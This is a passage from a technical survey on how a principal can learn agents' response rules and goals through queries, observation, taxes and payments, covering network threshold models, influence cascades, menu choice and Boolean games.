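Even so, exact thresholds are worth knowing, because small differences can have large effects. In an example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, 100 people in a crowd have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, only one person would riot.

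### Submitting all the queries together

Adiga, Kuhlman and colleagues assume that the principal knows the network but not the rules. The principal must submit all its queries together in batch mode, but in adaptive mode it can choose each query based on earlier answers, as in the game Twenty Questions.

An agent with d neighbours sees between 0 and d + 1 ones, counting its own state, so its symmetric rule is a table with d + 2 entries. Each query reveals one entry of each agent's table. If D is the largest number of neighbours of any agent, a batch therefore needs at least D + 2 queries. Filling every agent's table with the same few queries is difficult because the agents' neighbourhoods overlap.

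The solution is to colour the network. The principal first links any two agents who are neighbours or share a neighbour, which gives the squared graph, and then colours the agents so that no two linked agents have the same colour. The first query sets every agent to state 0. The second sets the agents of colour 1 to state 1, and each later query adds the agents of the next colour until every agent is in state 1.

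This works because an agent and its neighbours all have different colours, since any two of them are linked in the squared graph. From one query to the next, the number of 1s among them therefore either stays the same or rises by one. It starts at 0 and ends at d + 1, so it takes every value in between, and the answers fill the agent's whole table.

In a ring of 3,000 agents, each has two neighbours, and the principal can colour them 1, 2, 3 in a repeating pattern. Four queries then reveal all 3,000 rules, and since D + 2 is 4, no batch could be smaller.

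In general, an agent has at most D neighbours, and each of them has at most D − 1 others, so the agent has at most D + D(D − 1) = D² links in the squared graph. The principal can go through the agents one at a time and give each the first colour that none of its linked agents has. It then never needs more than D² + 1 colours, and of course never more than n, the number of agents. With the all-zero query added, the batch has at most

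min(D² + 2, n + 1)

queries.

Adiga, Kuhlman and colleagues prove that any complete batch whose queries only ever switch more agents on can be turned into a colouring of the squared graph. Finding the shortest batch of this kind is therefore as hard as finding the colouring with the fewest colours, an NP-complete problem for which no fast general method is known. A principal can avoid colouring by using random queries. When D is large, on the order of D^1.5 · log n random queries fill every table with probability at least 1 − 1/n.

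### What the principal saves by adapting

In a star network with 1,024 agents, one hub is the neighbour of all the others, and they have no other neighbours. The hub sees anything from 0 to 1,024 ones, so a batch needs 1,025 queries.

Suppose the principal knows that all the rules are threshold rules and can adapt its queries. The hub's threshold has 1,026 possible values, from 0 (always choose 1) to 1,025 (never choose 1). The principal first sets 512 agents to state 1. If the hub moves to 1, its threshold is at most 512, and otherwise it is at least 513. Either result rules out half the values, and repeating this halving identifies the threshold after 11 queries. Each of the other agents sees only itself and the hub, so three more queries identify all their rules, bringing the total to 14. These three queries set everyone to 0, everyone to 1, and only the hub to 1.

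Halving works because a hub that moves to state 1 when it sees 512 ones would also do so if it saw 600. A symmetric rule doesn't allow this inference, because each entry in the hub's table could be 0 or 1 whatever the others are. Even an adaptive principal would therefore need 1,025 queries, one for each entry.

In some networks, adapting the queries to earlier answers also doesn't help when all the rules are threshold rules. In a complete network, where all agents are neighbours, every agent sees the same number of 1s. Suppose their thresholds are 1, 2, 3, up to n. If the principal never tries a query with exactly k ones, it cannot tell whether agent k has threshold k or k + 1, so it needs all n + 1 queries. Many social networks lie between these extremes, with a few hubs and many agents who have few neighbours. For instance, if the number of agents with x neighbours is proportional to 1/x³,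 the number of adaptive queries grows only as the square root of n.

Adiga, Kuhlman and colleagues tested their methods on more than 20 networks, most of them real. The table gives some results. For the adaptive method, every agent's threshold was half the number of states it could count, plus one half, which is roughly a majority rule.

| Network | Agents | D | Colouring batch | Adaptive queries |
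|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 43,953 | 223 | 225 | 53 |
| Enron email | 33,696 | 1,383 | 1,385 | 624 |
| Epinions reviews | 75,879 | 3,044 | 3,046 | 294 |
| Wikipedia votes | 7,115 | 1,065 | 1,067 | 114 |
| Physics co-authors | 11,204 | 491 | 619 | 72 |
| Complete network | 1,000 | 999 | 1,001 | 8 |

On most of the real networks the colouring batch had exactly D + 2 queries, the fewest possible. It took 38 queries, about three times the minimum, on random networks in which everyone had 10 or 12 neighbours.

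The adaptive results depend heavily on the thresholds. When the researchers drew each threshold at random from its full range, the adaptive method needed many more queries on the real networks, though always fewer than 1.5D. With that many queries, the colouring batch can be the better choice, and it also works for symmetric rules. But on every network studied, the first tenth of the adaptive method's queries removed about 95% of the uncertainty about the thresholds, so a principal who needs only approximate answers can stop much earlier.

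Most of the networks were real, but the researchers assigned the thresholds themselves, and the simulated agents never made mistakes. A single wrong answer can make a binary search permanently discard the half that contains the true threshold. The method also requires setting the agents' states, which no one could do for 43,953 Facebook users. It suits a principal who runs the agents, such as computer programs, or who can stage a small experiment.

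### When the principal does not know the network

Rosenkrantz, Adiga and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Learning the Topology and Behavior of a Networked Dynamical System*, drop the assumption that the principal knows which agents are neighbours. Their method puts the agents in any order and switches them on one at a time. Suppose agent 5 first moves to state 1 when agent 4 is switched on. Agent 4 must then be one of the agents that agent 5 responds to, since otherwise switching it on would have made no difference. They call agent 4 the anchor for agent 5.

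The anchor puts agent 5 exactly at its tipping point, where a change in a single neighbour's state can change its own. With agents 1 to 4 in state 1, the principal switches each of the first three to 0 in turn. If agent 5 drops to 0 only when agent 2 is switched, then agent 2 is a neighbour and agents 1 and 3 are not. Agent 5's threshold is therefore 2, met by agents 2 and 4. To test a later agent, such as agent 6, the principal sets only agents 2 and 6 to 1. If agent 5 moves to 1, agent 6 is a neighbour.

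The principal can test every possible anchor in one batch of n² + 1 queries, or about a million for 1,000 agents. This also works for symmetric rules. An adaptive principal can switch off half the candidates at once and narrow down from there, so it needs about log n queries for each neighbour it finds. For a network with m links, the total is on the order of n + m log n queries.

The adaptive method takes far fewer queries than a batch if the network is sparse. One of the test networks, from the music site Last.fm, has n = 7,624 users and m = 27,806 links. A batch would take 58 million queries, while the adaptive bound is about 725,000, using the formula n + 2m log₂ n with the constant implied by the researchers' program. In a dense network, the adaptive method can need more queries than the batch. Networks in which an agent's neighbours tend to be linked to each other needed fewer queries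 than the bound, because one query can identify the same agent as a neighbour of several others.

Random orderings also save queries. In a random order, each neighbour of an agent is equally likely to become its anchor, so after enough orderings every neighbour has probably been the anchor at least once. About nD log n queries in a single batch are enough. Any single batch needs at least about n log n queries, even if all the rules are threshold rules.

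If two agents never change their state in response to anyone, the principal cannot learn from any query whether they are neighbours. The link has no effect on what either agent does, so the principal can predict their behaviour without knowing about it. But if the principal later pays one of them to become responsive, that agent could react to neighbours that no earlier query had revealed.

### How much of this a principal can learn by watching

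A principal that cannot set the agents' states may still see them in many different states over time. What it learns then depends on which states occur, so the usual standard of success is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The examples are drawn at random from some distribution, and with probability at least 1 − δ the learned model must be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution. A class of systems is efficiently PAC learnable if an algorithm can achieve this in polynomial time for any ε and δ. A model that meets this standard can still be wrong on states that rarely occur, which are often the ones a principal cares about when it plans to intervene.

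If the principal knows the network, watching works well. Qiu, Adiga and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learnability of Dynamical Systems Over Multilayer Networks*, study a principal who sees snapshots, each consisting of all the agents' states and their next states. For each agent, it finds the largest number of 1s that the agent saw before moving to state 0, and sets the threshold one higher. It needs at most

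(1/ε) · σ · log(σ/δ)

snapshots, where σ is the number of agents whose rules it does not know. For 1,000 unknown thresholds, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 99,000 snapshots, after which it can predict the next state of all 1,000 agents at once nine times out of ten. The number does not depend on how many neighbours the agents have. If agents respond to several kinds of tie, such as friends and colleagues, with a separate threshold for each, σ in the formula becomes σ times the number of kinds.

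In *Learning the Topology and Behavior of Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Qiu, Adiga and colleagues (2024) show that when the network is unknown as well, on the order of n²/ε snapshots contain enough information to learn the system. But they also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can PAC learn such systems unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists think is false. This holds even if the principal knows that the network is a tree and that every threshold is 2.

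By comparison, n² + 1 queries reveal the whole system exactly. Up to the factor 1/ε, the principal needs about as many observations in both cases. But a principal that only watches cannot isolate one possible link at a time. Its snapshots mix the effects of many neighbours, and finding a network that explains all of them together can take impossibly long.

Extra knowledge about the network can make the problem tractable. An efficient method exists if every agent has exactly one partner. Another exists if influence runs in one direction and each agent has only a few influencers, because the principal can then try every small set of influencers for each agent separately. A third exists if the principal already knows the network except for at most one missing link per agent.

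In *On the Limits of PAC Learning of Networks from Opinion Dynamics*, Chistikov, Estrada and colleagues (2026) study whether it helps to know the agents' rule in advance, and find that it depends on the rule. In their model each agent holds one of two opinions, and the principal wants to know whose opinions influence it. Suppose an agent changes its mind only when all its influencers disagree with it. The principal can then rule out anyone who did not disagree with the agent before every change. If Ann, Bob and Carla disagreed with it before one change, and Bob, Carla and Dan before another, its influencers must be among Bob and Carla. Learning is also efficient if the agent has few influencers and changes its mind unless more than a fixed number of them agree with it.

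However, if agents follow the majority of their influencers, the problem is again intractable unless NP = RP. Here too, the principal can do better by changing the agents' opinions. Chistikov and colleagues cite an earlier method that does this to learn majority networks exactly in polynomial time.

For a principal who can't set the agents' states, Chistikov and colleagues offer a heuristic called Waterfall, which adds influencers one at a time and gives priority to observations that are still unexplained. In 98.13% of trials on random networks with 10 to 50 agents and 10 to 50 observations, it found a set of influencers that fitted the data, though not necessarily the true one. A set that fits 50 observations could be quite wrong, because by the paper's formula, predicting one of 50 agents with 90% accuracy takes on the order of 500 observations.

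### When the principal sees only the start and the end

Often a principal does not see individual steps. It may know who started a rumour and who had heard it a week later, but not who told whom. Such a record is called a cascade. From many cascades, the principal can try to learn the influence function, which takes any set of starters and gives each agent's probability of eventually becoming active.

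*Learnability of Influence in Networks* (Narasimhan, Parkes and Singer, 2015) proves that influence functions are PAC learnable in three common models when the principal knows the network. In the linear threshold model, an agent becomes active once the total weight of its active neighbours reaches its threshold. In the independent cascade model, each newly active agent has one chance to activate each neighbour, with some probability. In the voter model, each agent copies a randomly chosen neighbour or keeps its opinion. With n agents and r links, (n + r)/ε, n³r/ε² and n/ε² cascades are enough for the three models respectively, ignoring constants and logarithms.

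For 1,000 agents, 5,000 links and ε = 0.1, these come to 60,000, 500 trillion and 100,000. The second number shows that the problem is solvable in principle, but it doesn't indicate how much data a principal should collect. In simulations, far fewer cascades were enough for networks about half that size.

If the principal sees when each agent became active, it can fit each agent separately, which in the linear threshold model takes only a set of linear programs. Without these times, finding thresholds and weights that explain all the cascades is computationally hard in general.

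Small errors in estimating the agents' rules can add up to large errors in the influence function. Narasimhan and colleagues describe a chain of agents who always pass a message on, so the message is certain to reach the end. If the principal estimated each agent's probability of passing it on as 0.99 instead of 1, the principal would calculate a 37% chance of the message reaching the end of a 100-step chain, and a chance of about 1 in 23,000 for a 1,000-step chain.

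Real records of cascades are usually incomplete. He, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Influence Functions from Incomplete Observations*, assume that the principal sees each activation with probability r, independently of the others. They give every agent an imaginary reporter that becomes active with probability r whenever the agent does. The principal sees all the reporters, so it can learn their influence function from complete data and divide by r to get the agents' influence function. In the linear threshold and independent cascade models, their bound on the number of cascades the principal needs grows as 1/r⁴, so losing half the activations multiplies the bound by 16.

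That method would take too long to compute, so He and colleagues also built a practical one. It adjusts the likelihood of the observed data to equal, on average over the missing data, the likelihood of the complete data. On simulated networks of 512 agents with 8,192 cascades, the method made up almost entirely for the loss of half the activations. They also tested it on MemeTracker, a record of phrases spreading through blogs and news sites, after deleting 20% of the activations at random. Its error was 18% lower than that of the best method that ignored the missing data.

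The principal has to know r, at least roughly. If it never sees anyone become active, it cannot tell whether nothing spread or its records missed everything. In the simulations, moderate errors in r did only moderate harm. But all these tests dropped observations at random, and a principal whose records always miss the same agents would need a different method.

Even a perfect influence function reveals less about the agents' goals than their response rules do. He and colleagues do not require the learned weights to match the true ones, as long as the predictions are right. Correct predictions are enough for a company choosing whom to send free samples to, but not for a principal who wants to know what would make a particular agent change its mind.

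### One person's rule for choosing from a menu

The contrast between setting the situation and only watching it also appears with a single agent. In *Comparison-Based Choices*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander (2017) consider a person who repeatedly chooses one option from a menu of k. People often avoid extremes. Offered a mediocre product for $10, a good one for $15 and an excellent one for $20, they tend to take the good one. If an outstanding product for $25 replaces the $10 one, they are more likely to take the excellent one. No fixed ranking of the products explains both choices, so a principal who assumed that people always pick their favourite would find the data contradictory.

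Kleinberg and colleagues suppose instead that the options lie on a hidden scale, such as from bland to exotic, and that the person always picks the option at a certain position on the menu, such as the middle one of three. The principal knows neither the scale nor the position. It shows a menu of k options, removes whatever the person picks, adds a new option, and repeats until there are no new options to add. The k − 1 options left at the end are ones the person would never pick from any menu.

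These leftovers turn every later menu into a comparison of two options. If the person always picks the middle-priced of three wines, the leftovers are the cheapest and the most expensive. When the principal offers the cheapest with two others, the person picks the cheaper of those two. By always adding the same leftover, the principal can sort all the remaining wines with a standard sorting algorithm, and one final menu reveals the position. In total, this takes on the order of n log n queries for n options. With 100 wines and menus of three, about 660 queries are enough to predict the choice from any of the 161,700 possible menus.

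Finding the position alone takes only k + 1 queries, however many options there are. The principal takes any k + 1 options and offers each menu formed by leaving out one of them. Across these menus the person picks only two different options, and the number of times she picks the less frequent one gives her position, counted from one end of the scale or the other.

The method also works for a population in which people pick different positions on the same scale, or for one person whose position varies at random. It still takes on the order of n log n queries if every position has some chance of being picked and no two are equally likely. A principal who sees only randomly chosen menus can predict almost all choices after seeing a small fraction of the possible menus, provided it knows the position and the position is not at either end. That fraction shrinks towards zero as the number of options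 grows.

The principal cannot learn from any data of this kind which way the scale runs. Someone who picks the second of five restaurants, counting from the bland end, makes the same choices as someone who picks the fourth, counting from the exotic end. The principal can therefore predict every choice a person makes without knowing whether that person prefers slightly bland or slightly exotic food.

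## Inferring logical goals with taxes: Boolean games

A principal that knows an agent's response rule can predict the agent's next move without knowing whether it has a goal. Taxes can help the principal find out, because agents pay avoidable taxes only to pursue a goal. In *Boolean Games*, Adiga, Kraus and colleagues build a complete method on this idea for agents whose goals are logical formulas.

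### What a tax can and cannot change

In a Boolean game, exactly one agent controls each variable and sets it to true (1) or false (0). An agent's goal may also contain variables that other agents control.

Wooldridge and colleagues express the agents' priorities, goal first and costs second, as a utility function. Let e be what the agent pays for its choice, in costs and taxes together, and let M be the most it could pay for any choice. Then

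u = 1 + M − e if the goal is true, and u = −e if it is false.

An agent's utility is at least 1 if it achieves its goal and at most 0 if it does not. Higher taxes also raise M, so no tax can make an agent give up a goal it can achieve.

Wooldridge and colleagues show that taxes can only select among the equilibria of the same game without costs or taxes, where agents care only about their goals. An outcome is an equilibrium of that simpler game exactly when no agent that misses its goal could achieve it by changing its own variables. The principal can make any such outcome an equilibrium of the game with costs by taxing every departure from it, and a tax slightly larger than the largest cost an agent could save is enough.

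Levit, Grinshpoun and colleagues (2013), in *Taxation Search in Boolean Games*, call an outcome special if some agent misses its goal there but could achieve it by changing its own variables. They prove that a game has no equilibrium under any tax exactly when all its outcomes are special. Their main example is a grid of traffic lights. Each light coordinates with its neighbours either north–south or east–west, and its goal is to match both neighbours along one of these lines. If all the lights choose the same direction, they all achieve their goals, so that outcome is not special and some tax always produces an equilibrium. On random grids of up to 36 lights, the smallest such tax was about 4% of the costs already in the game. Finding it took about 900,000 steps on the largest grids, compared with about 2.5 trillion for checking every outcome.

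Side payments, which agents offer each other, are weaker than taxes. In *Tradeoffs between Incentive Mechanisms in Boolean Games*, Levit, Komarovsky and colleagues prove that if side payments can make an outcome an equilibrium, taxes can too.

All of this steering requires knowing the agents' goals. A principal that doesn't know them cannot tell which outcomes are special, so it cannot be sure that the agents will have an equilibrium under the tax it chooses.

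### A taxation query

Adiga and colleagues assume that the principal knows which variables each agent controls and which variables appear in its goal, but not the goal formula. For example, the principal may know that an agent cares about p and q without knowing whether the agent wants both, either, or neither to be true.

In a taxation query, the principal puts a tax of one unit on one value of each variable and leaves the other untaxed. It also chooses some agents to inhibit. An inhibited agent cannot achieve its goal whatever happens, so it just avoids tax. The other agents are active and pursue their goals as usual. In the shorter conference version of *Boolean Games*, each agent's formula has an extra variable joined to it by "and", and the principal inhibits the agent by setting that variable to 0.

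The agents then settle into an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. The principal sees the value of every variable and learns whether each active agent achieved its goal. If there is no such equilibrium, the principal learns only that fact.

Suppose agent 1 controls x and wants x or y to be true, while agent 2 controls y and wants exactly one of them to be true. The principal taxes the value 0 for both variables. If both agents are active, the only equilibrium is x = 1 and y = 0. Agent 2 pays one unit of tax in this equilibrium, so the principal can infer that agent 2's goal would fail if both variables were 1. If the principal inhibits agent 2, both agents set their variables to 1 and pay no tax, and the principal learns nothing about agent 2's goal.

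### How a query can fail

A query is wasted if the agents have no equilibrium. Consider three agents who each control one variable:

| Agent | Controls | Wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 | x1 or x3 |
| 2 | x2 | x1 or x2 |
| 3 | x3 | x2 or x3 |

If the principal taxes the value 1, each agent sets its own variable to 1 only when the other variable in its goal is 0. In an equilibrium, x1 would therefore have to differ from x3, x2 from x1, and x3 from x2. Three variables with two possible values cannot all differ, so no equilibrium exists.

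The principal can avoid this failure by taxing the value 0 instead, since all three agents then choose 1. Some other games have no equilibrium under any tax. For example, if one agent wants p and q to be equal and the other wants them to differ, one of the two always misses its goal and can achieve it by switching.

A query can also produce an equilibrium but reveal too little about the agents' goals, as in the earlier game where two agents both want x1 = x2 and may choose 0 every time. Agent 1 chooses 0 even when the principal taxes it, so its goal must hold when both variables are 0 and fail when only x1 is 1. But the principal never sees what agent 1 does when x2 is 1, so four goals remain possible: both variables are 0, x1 is 0, the two are equal, or x2 is 1 whenever x1 is 1.

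### Why inhibition works

Adiga and colleagues avoid both failures by choosing which agents to leave active. They draw a goal overlap graph, which has a node for each agent and a link between any two agents whose goals share a variable, no matter who controls it. The principal leaves active only agents with no links between them and inhibits the rest. An equilibrium then exists for every tax of this kind, for the following reasons.

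1. Inhibited agents choose the untaxed value for every variable they control, because they have nothing to gain by paying.
2. An active agent also chooses the untaxed value for any variable it controls that does not appear in its own goal.
3. Now take a variable that appears in an active agent's goal but belongs to someone else. If the owner is inhibited, the variable has its untaxed value by step 1. If the owner is active, the variable cannot appear in the owner's goal, because active agents share no goal variables, so it has its untaxed value by step 2.
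4. Each active agent therefore faces fixed values for everything in its goal that it does not control, and it sets its own variables in the best way it can. No other active agent's goal contains a variable on which it might pay tax, and inhibited agents respond only to taxes. Nobody has a reason to change anything, so this is an equilibrium.

The first three steps hold in every equilibrium, so an active agent faces the same situation whichever equilibrium the agents reach. There can be many equilibria. For example, an agent that needs three of its own six variables to be 1, with a tax on each, can choose the three in 20 ways for the same total tax. Adiga and colleagues prove in the conference version that counting the equilibria is intractable in general, even with one agent. The principal doesn't have to count them, because an active agent achieves its goal in all of them or in none, and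 pays the same tax in each.

The untaxed assignment is the combination of all the untaxed values. If an active agent's goal holds there, the agent can and does achieve it without paying tax. If the goal fails there, the agent either pays tax to achieve it or does not achieve it. The principal can therefore infer from the response that the goal holds at the untaxed assignment exactly when the agent achieves it and pays no tax.

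This is enough to identify agent 1's goal in the game where both agents want x1 = x2. The principal inhibits agent 2 and taxes the value 0 for x2, so agent 2 sets x2 to 1. The principal also taxes the value 1 for x1, but agent 1 pays the tax and sets x1 to 1 anyway. This shows that agent 1's goal fails when only x2 is 1 and holds when both variables are 1. Equality is the only one of the four remaining goals that fits this behavior.

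### From taxes to membership queries

To test whether an agent's goal holds at an assignment, the principal taxes the opposite value of each variable. This gives the same answer that Angluin's learner would get from a membership query. Any procedure that learns a formula from some number of membership queries therefore also works with the same number of taxation queries.

An unrestricted formula over r variables can require 2^r queries, one for each assignment. That is 64 queries for six variables and more than a million for 20. If the goal is always true, the agent never needs to pay, so each query confirms only that the goal holds at one assignment. If the principal skips an assignment, the answers can't rule out a goal that is false only there.

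The principal needs far fewer queries if it knows what form the goal takes. For example, a threshold goal is true when at least k of its variables are 1. With six variables, k can be anything from 0, which makes the goal always true, to 7, which makes it impossible. The principal can find k by halving these eight possibilities three times.

Suppose the threshold is 5 and the agent controls two of the six variables. The principal first chooses an untaxed assignment with three 1s, all in variables that other agents control. The agent pays two units to set both of its own variables to 1 and achieves its goal. Since it had to pay, three 1s are not enough, and the threshold is between 4 and 7. The principal then tests five 1s. The agent achieves its goal without paying, so the threshold is 4 or 5. A final test with four 1s shows that it is 5.

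The principal can also question many agents at once. Active agents have no goal variables in common, so it can choose a different untaxed assignment for each of them in the same query. It colours the overlap graph so that linked agents always have different colours, then takes one colour at a time and inhibits everyone else. The total number of queries is at most

(number of colours) × (queries for the hardest goal).

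The table compares this with questioning 100 agents one by one, when each has a goal over six variables and three colours are enough. For a symmetric goal, as for a symmetric response rule, the principal has to test every possible number of 1s, here the seven values from 0 to 6.

| Type of goal | One agent | 100 agents, one by one | 100 agents in three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any formula | 64 | 6,400 | 192 |
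| Symmetric | 7 | 700 | 21 |
| Threshold | 3 | 300 | 9 |

Finding the fewest colours is again hard, but if no agent has more than D links, colouring the agents one at a time, as before, needs at most D + 1 colours.

### How many queries are necessary

Adiga and colleagues prove only upper bounds and leave lower bounds for future work. For a single agent with an unrestricted goal, however, the always-true example shows that 2^r queries can be necessary. For more structured goals, the principal can sometimes use far fewer queries than the bound.

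One reason is that the method uses only a yes-or-no answer and ignores how much tax the agent pays. Wooldridge and colleagues note that when each taxed value costs one unit, an agent's tax equals the number of its variables that differ from their untaxed values. In the threshold example, the agent paid two units when three other variables were already 1. It would pay no more than it needed to, so its threshold had to be 3 + 2 = 5, and the other two queries were unnecessary. If an agent controls all six variables in its goal, one query always reveals the threshold. The principal taxes every 1 and counts how many the agent chooses. If the agent chooses none, its report of success or failure shows whether the threshold is 0 or 7. But an agent that controls none of its goal variables never pays for its goal, so the principal gets only yes-or-no answers, and three queries are the fewest that can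 distinguish eight thresholds.

The number of colours can also be much larger than necessary. Suppose 100 agents each have a threshold goal over six variables. One variable, such as whether a bridge is open, appears in every goal, and each agent's other five appear in no one else's. The overlap graph links every pair of agents, so the method needs 100 colours and 300 queries. But if an agent outside this group controls the bridge and the principal inhibits that agent, the bridge has its untaxed value in every equilibrium, and the proof still works with all 100 agents active. Four queries are then enough. The fourth is needed only because, in the last round of halving, some agents may need a test with the bridge open and others with it closed.

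### What the principal has to know

The principal must know which variables appear in each goal, which is a strong assumption when the goal itself is unknown. For unrestricted goals, the principal can safely include irrelevant variables, although each one doubles the number of assignments to test and may add links to the graph. Leaving out a relevant variable can produce wrong answers without any warning.

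The method also assumes that taxes are the agents' only costs. The agent in the earlier example wants q or r to be true and pays 10 units to make q true. To test the assignment with q true and r false, the principal taxes making q false and making r true by one unit each. The agent would rather pay those two units than the 10 for q, so it makes only r true. The principal then wrongly concludes that the goal fails when only q is true. If each tax is 11 units, the agent makes only q true and the principal gets the right answer. A principal that does not know the agents' costs therefore needs taxes larger than any cost an agent could save on a single variable.

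Agents do not need much reasoning ability to give the yes-or-no answers. Finding a way to satisfy a complicated formula can be intractable, and Wooldridge and colleagues prove that checking whether an outcome is an equilibrium is computationally hard even with one agent. But an agent whose goal holds at the untaxed assignment only has to notice that it can achieve the goal without paying tax. If the goal fails there, the principal reaches the same conclusion whether or not the agent finds another way to achieve it. Inferring a goal from the amount of tax paid is riskier, because an agent that overlooks the cheapest solution pays too much and appears to have a different goal.

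### The experiments

Adiga and colleagues tested the method on simulated games with threshold goals. They generated random networks as overlap graphs, gave each pair of linked agents a variable that appeared only in those two agents' goals, and added more variables so that every agent controlled part of its own goal. They drew the thresholds at random.

One set of tests used 100 to 440 agents, each with a minimum of 50 or 100 links. When the principal questioned the agents one by one, the number of queries rose with the number of agents. With colouring, the number of queries depended mainly on the largest number of links any agent had.

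Colouring saves more queries when the graph is sparser. An agent with 50 links has at least 50 variables in its goal, so the principal needs about six queries to find its threshold, and roughly 2,600 to go through 440 such agents one by one. If no agent had more than 70 links, colouring would require at most 71 colours and about 500 queries, at seven per colour. With only 100 such agents, colouring would save few queries or none.

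Another set of tests measured computing time for 1,000 to 36,000 agents with at least 50 links each, assuming that 20 processors could search for the thresholds of one colour in parallel. The time rose slowly with colouring and much faster without it. Colouring took about three to six milliseconds in the smaller games.

These results confirm the savings for graphs of this kind, but they do not show that the method would work on real agents. The simulated agents always reached an equilibrium and never made a mistake. The tests did not cover other types of goal, or a principal with wrong information about which variables matter. They also measured computing time, whereas a principal with real agents would have to wait for them to settle after each query.

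Suppose each yes-or-no answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. A single wrong answer always leads to the wrong threshold, and all three answers about a six-variable threshold would be correct only 73% of the time, so the principal would misjudge about 27 out of 100 agents. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer would reduce this to two or three, but it would take 45 queries instead of 9.

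### When agents do not report success

So far the principal has learned whether each active agent achieved its goal. If it sees only the variables, it cannot tell whether an agent that pays no tax has a goal that already holds at the untaxed assignment or one that the agent cannot achieve.

Adiga and colleagues show that the principal can still learn a threshold between 1 and r if the agent controls q ≥ 1 of its r goal variables. The principal inhibits every other agent and taxes setting any variable to 1. If the agent sets some of its own goal variables to 1, the number it sets is the threshold. If it sets none, the threshold must be greater than q, because the agent would otherwise have paid the tax to reach it.

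The principal then helps the agent by making 1 the untaxed value for j of the other agents' variables. At the smallest j that lets the agent reach its goal, the agent sets all q of its variables to 1, and the threshold is q + j. Binary search, which Adiga and colleagues propose for finding this j, does not work because the agent sets its variables to 0 both when j is too small for it to reach the threshold and when j is so large that the others have already reached it. With six variables, a threshold of 3 and one variable of its own, the agent chooses 1 only when j is exactly 2. A principal that tries j = 4 and sees a 0 cannot tell whether to try a larger or smaller j next.

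The method is easy to repair, although it then takes more queries. Whenever the agent sets m of its variables to 1, the threshold is j + m. Each query can therefore detect q different thresholds, and the principal can try j = 0, q, 2q and so on, stopping at r − q. This takes about r/q queries. With six variables, an agent that controls three of them needs at most two queries, but an agent that controls one may need five. No other order of queries would lower that maximum of five, because each query tests only one threshold.

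The threshold goal that is always true still cannot be told apart from the one that is never true. In both cases the agent just avoids tax. Its utilities under the two goals differ by a constant, so the two games are strategically equivalent and no tax could separate them. Other types of goal produce more such pairs. For example, an agent that controls only p behaves the same way whether it wants q to be true or false. If agents report whether they achieved their goals, the reports provide evidence that their behaviour alone could not.

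### How realistic is inhibition?

Inhibited agents always choose the untaxed values, so the principal effectively dictates their actions. Adiga and colleagues justify this much control by citing games like the one in which one agent wants p and q to be equal and the other wants them to differ. Without inhibition, every query in that game would return no equilibrium. They also mention a scheme for charging electric cars that bars some vehicles from charging at certain times to avoid overloading the system.

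The defence shows that some games require a power of this kind, but it does not show that many principals have it. The operator of a charging network can switch off a charger, and a researcher can fix what some participants or programs do in an experiment. But a tax authority cannot make most of an industry stop pursuing profit while it studies the remaining firms. Inhibition is close to the laboratory condition that Sprumont required, where every agent but one has a single available action. Adiga and colleagues improve on that condition by studying many agents at once, but the principal still has to control the other agents.

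How much control the principal needs depends on how the agents' goals overlap. If no two agents share a goal variable, one colour is enough and the principal doesn't have to inhibit anyone. Even when goals overlap, a tax without inhibition may lead to an equilibrium. An agent that pays tax there reveals something about its goal, although the principal cannot choose which assignment to test. A principal could therefore start with taxes alone and use inhibition only for the goals that remain unclear. Agents with numerical utilities instead of logical goals will give up any outcome if paid enough, so the principal can pay them instead of inhibiting them.

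According to the conference version, this was the first work on inference in Boolean games, to its authors' knowledge. Later research on taxes and rewards in these games still assumes that the principal knows the agents' goals. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, 2023) extends steering to agents that act repeatedly and have goals about the whole course of events, such as keeping a condition true for ever. The principal in that model can fix its taxes in advance or vary them with the circumstances.

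*Principal-Agent Boolean Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) studies a principal that sees only some of the variables and can reward agents only for what it sees. In one example, the principal wants the second agent's variable to be true but sees only the first agent's. It cannot distinguish an equilibrium where the second variable is true from one where it is false, so it cannot tell whether it got what it wanted. Hidden variables would also obstruct inference, because a principal cannot tax a choice it never sees. It could not set a hidden variable's value in a query or tell whether an agent had made a special effort to change it.

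## Learning utilities by paying agents that learn

A large enough payment can get an agent with a numerical utility function to take any action, so a principal can learn the agent's goal by finding out how much money changes its behaviour. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang and colleagues show how to do this with agents that may never reach an equilibrium.

The agents play the same game repeatedly. In each round, the principal sets a nonnegative payment for every action of every agent. The payment adds to the agent's utility, which lies between 0 and 1. The principal then sees each agent's choice probabilities and can change the payments for the next round, so every round is a query.

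The number of rounds depends on ε and C. The accuracy ε is the largest error the principal accepts in any learned utility, up to strategic equivalence. The constant C measures how well the agents learn, in that each agent's regret over T rounds is at most C√T.

### Raising a payment until the agent switches

Suppose a single agent has two actions, A worth 0.75 and B worth 0.25, and the principal pays only for B. An agent that always takes the best action switches to B once the payment exceeds 0.5, the difference between the two utilities. The principal can find this point to within 0.01 in seven queries by repeatedly halving the range of possible payments. It can also start at zero and raise the payment by 0.01 each round. That takes about 50 queries but costs about 0.5 in total, because the principal pays nothing until the agent switches.

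*Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024) studies a principal who pays a single agent that knows its own rewards. In *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024), the agent is still learning its rewards and sometimes explores by choosing an action regardless of the payments, so the principal can infer little from a single unexpected choice.

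A no-regret learner is harder still to test, because it can react to the whole history of the game, not just the current payment. Suppose the principal pays nothing for 1,000 rounds, during which A earns the agent 500 more than B would have. The principal then offers 0.6 per round for playing B, which makes B better by 0.1 per round. A learner that compares the actions' total payoffs so far keeps playing A for another 5,000 rounds, until B's total catches up. It has no regret during that time, since A is still the best fixed action over the whole game so far. A principal who watched only the first few thousand rounds would wrongly conclude that 0.6 was too little.

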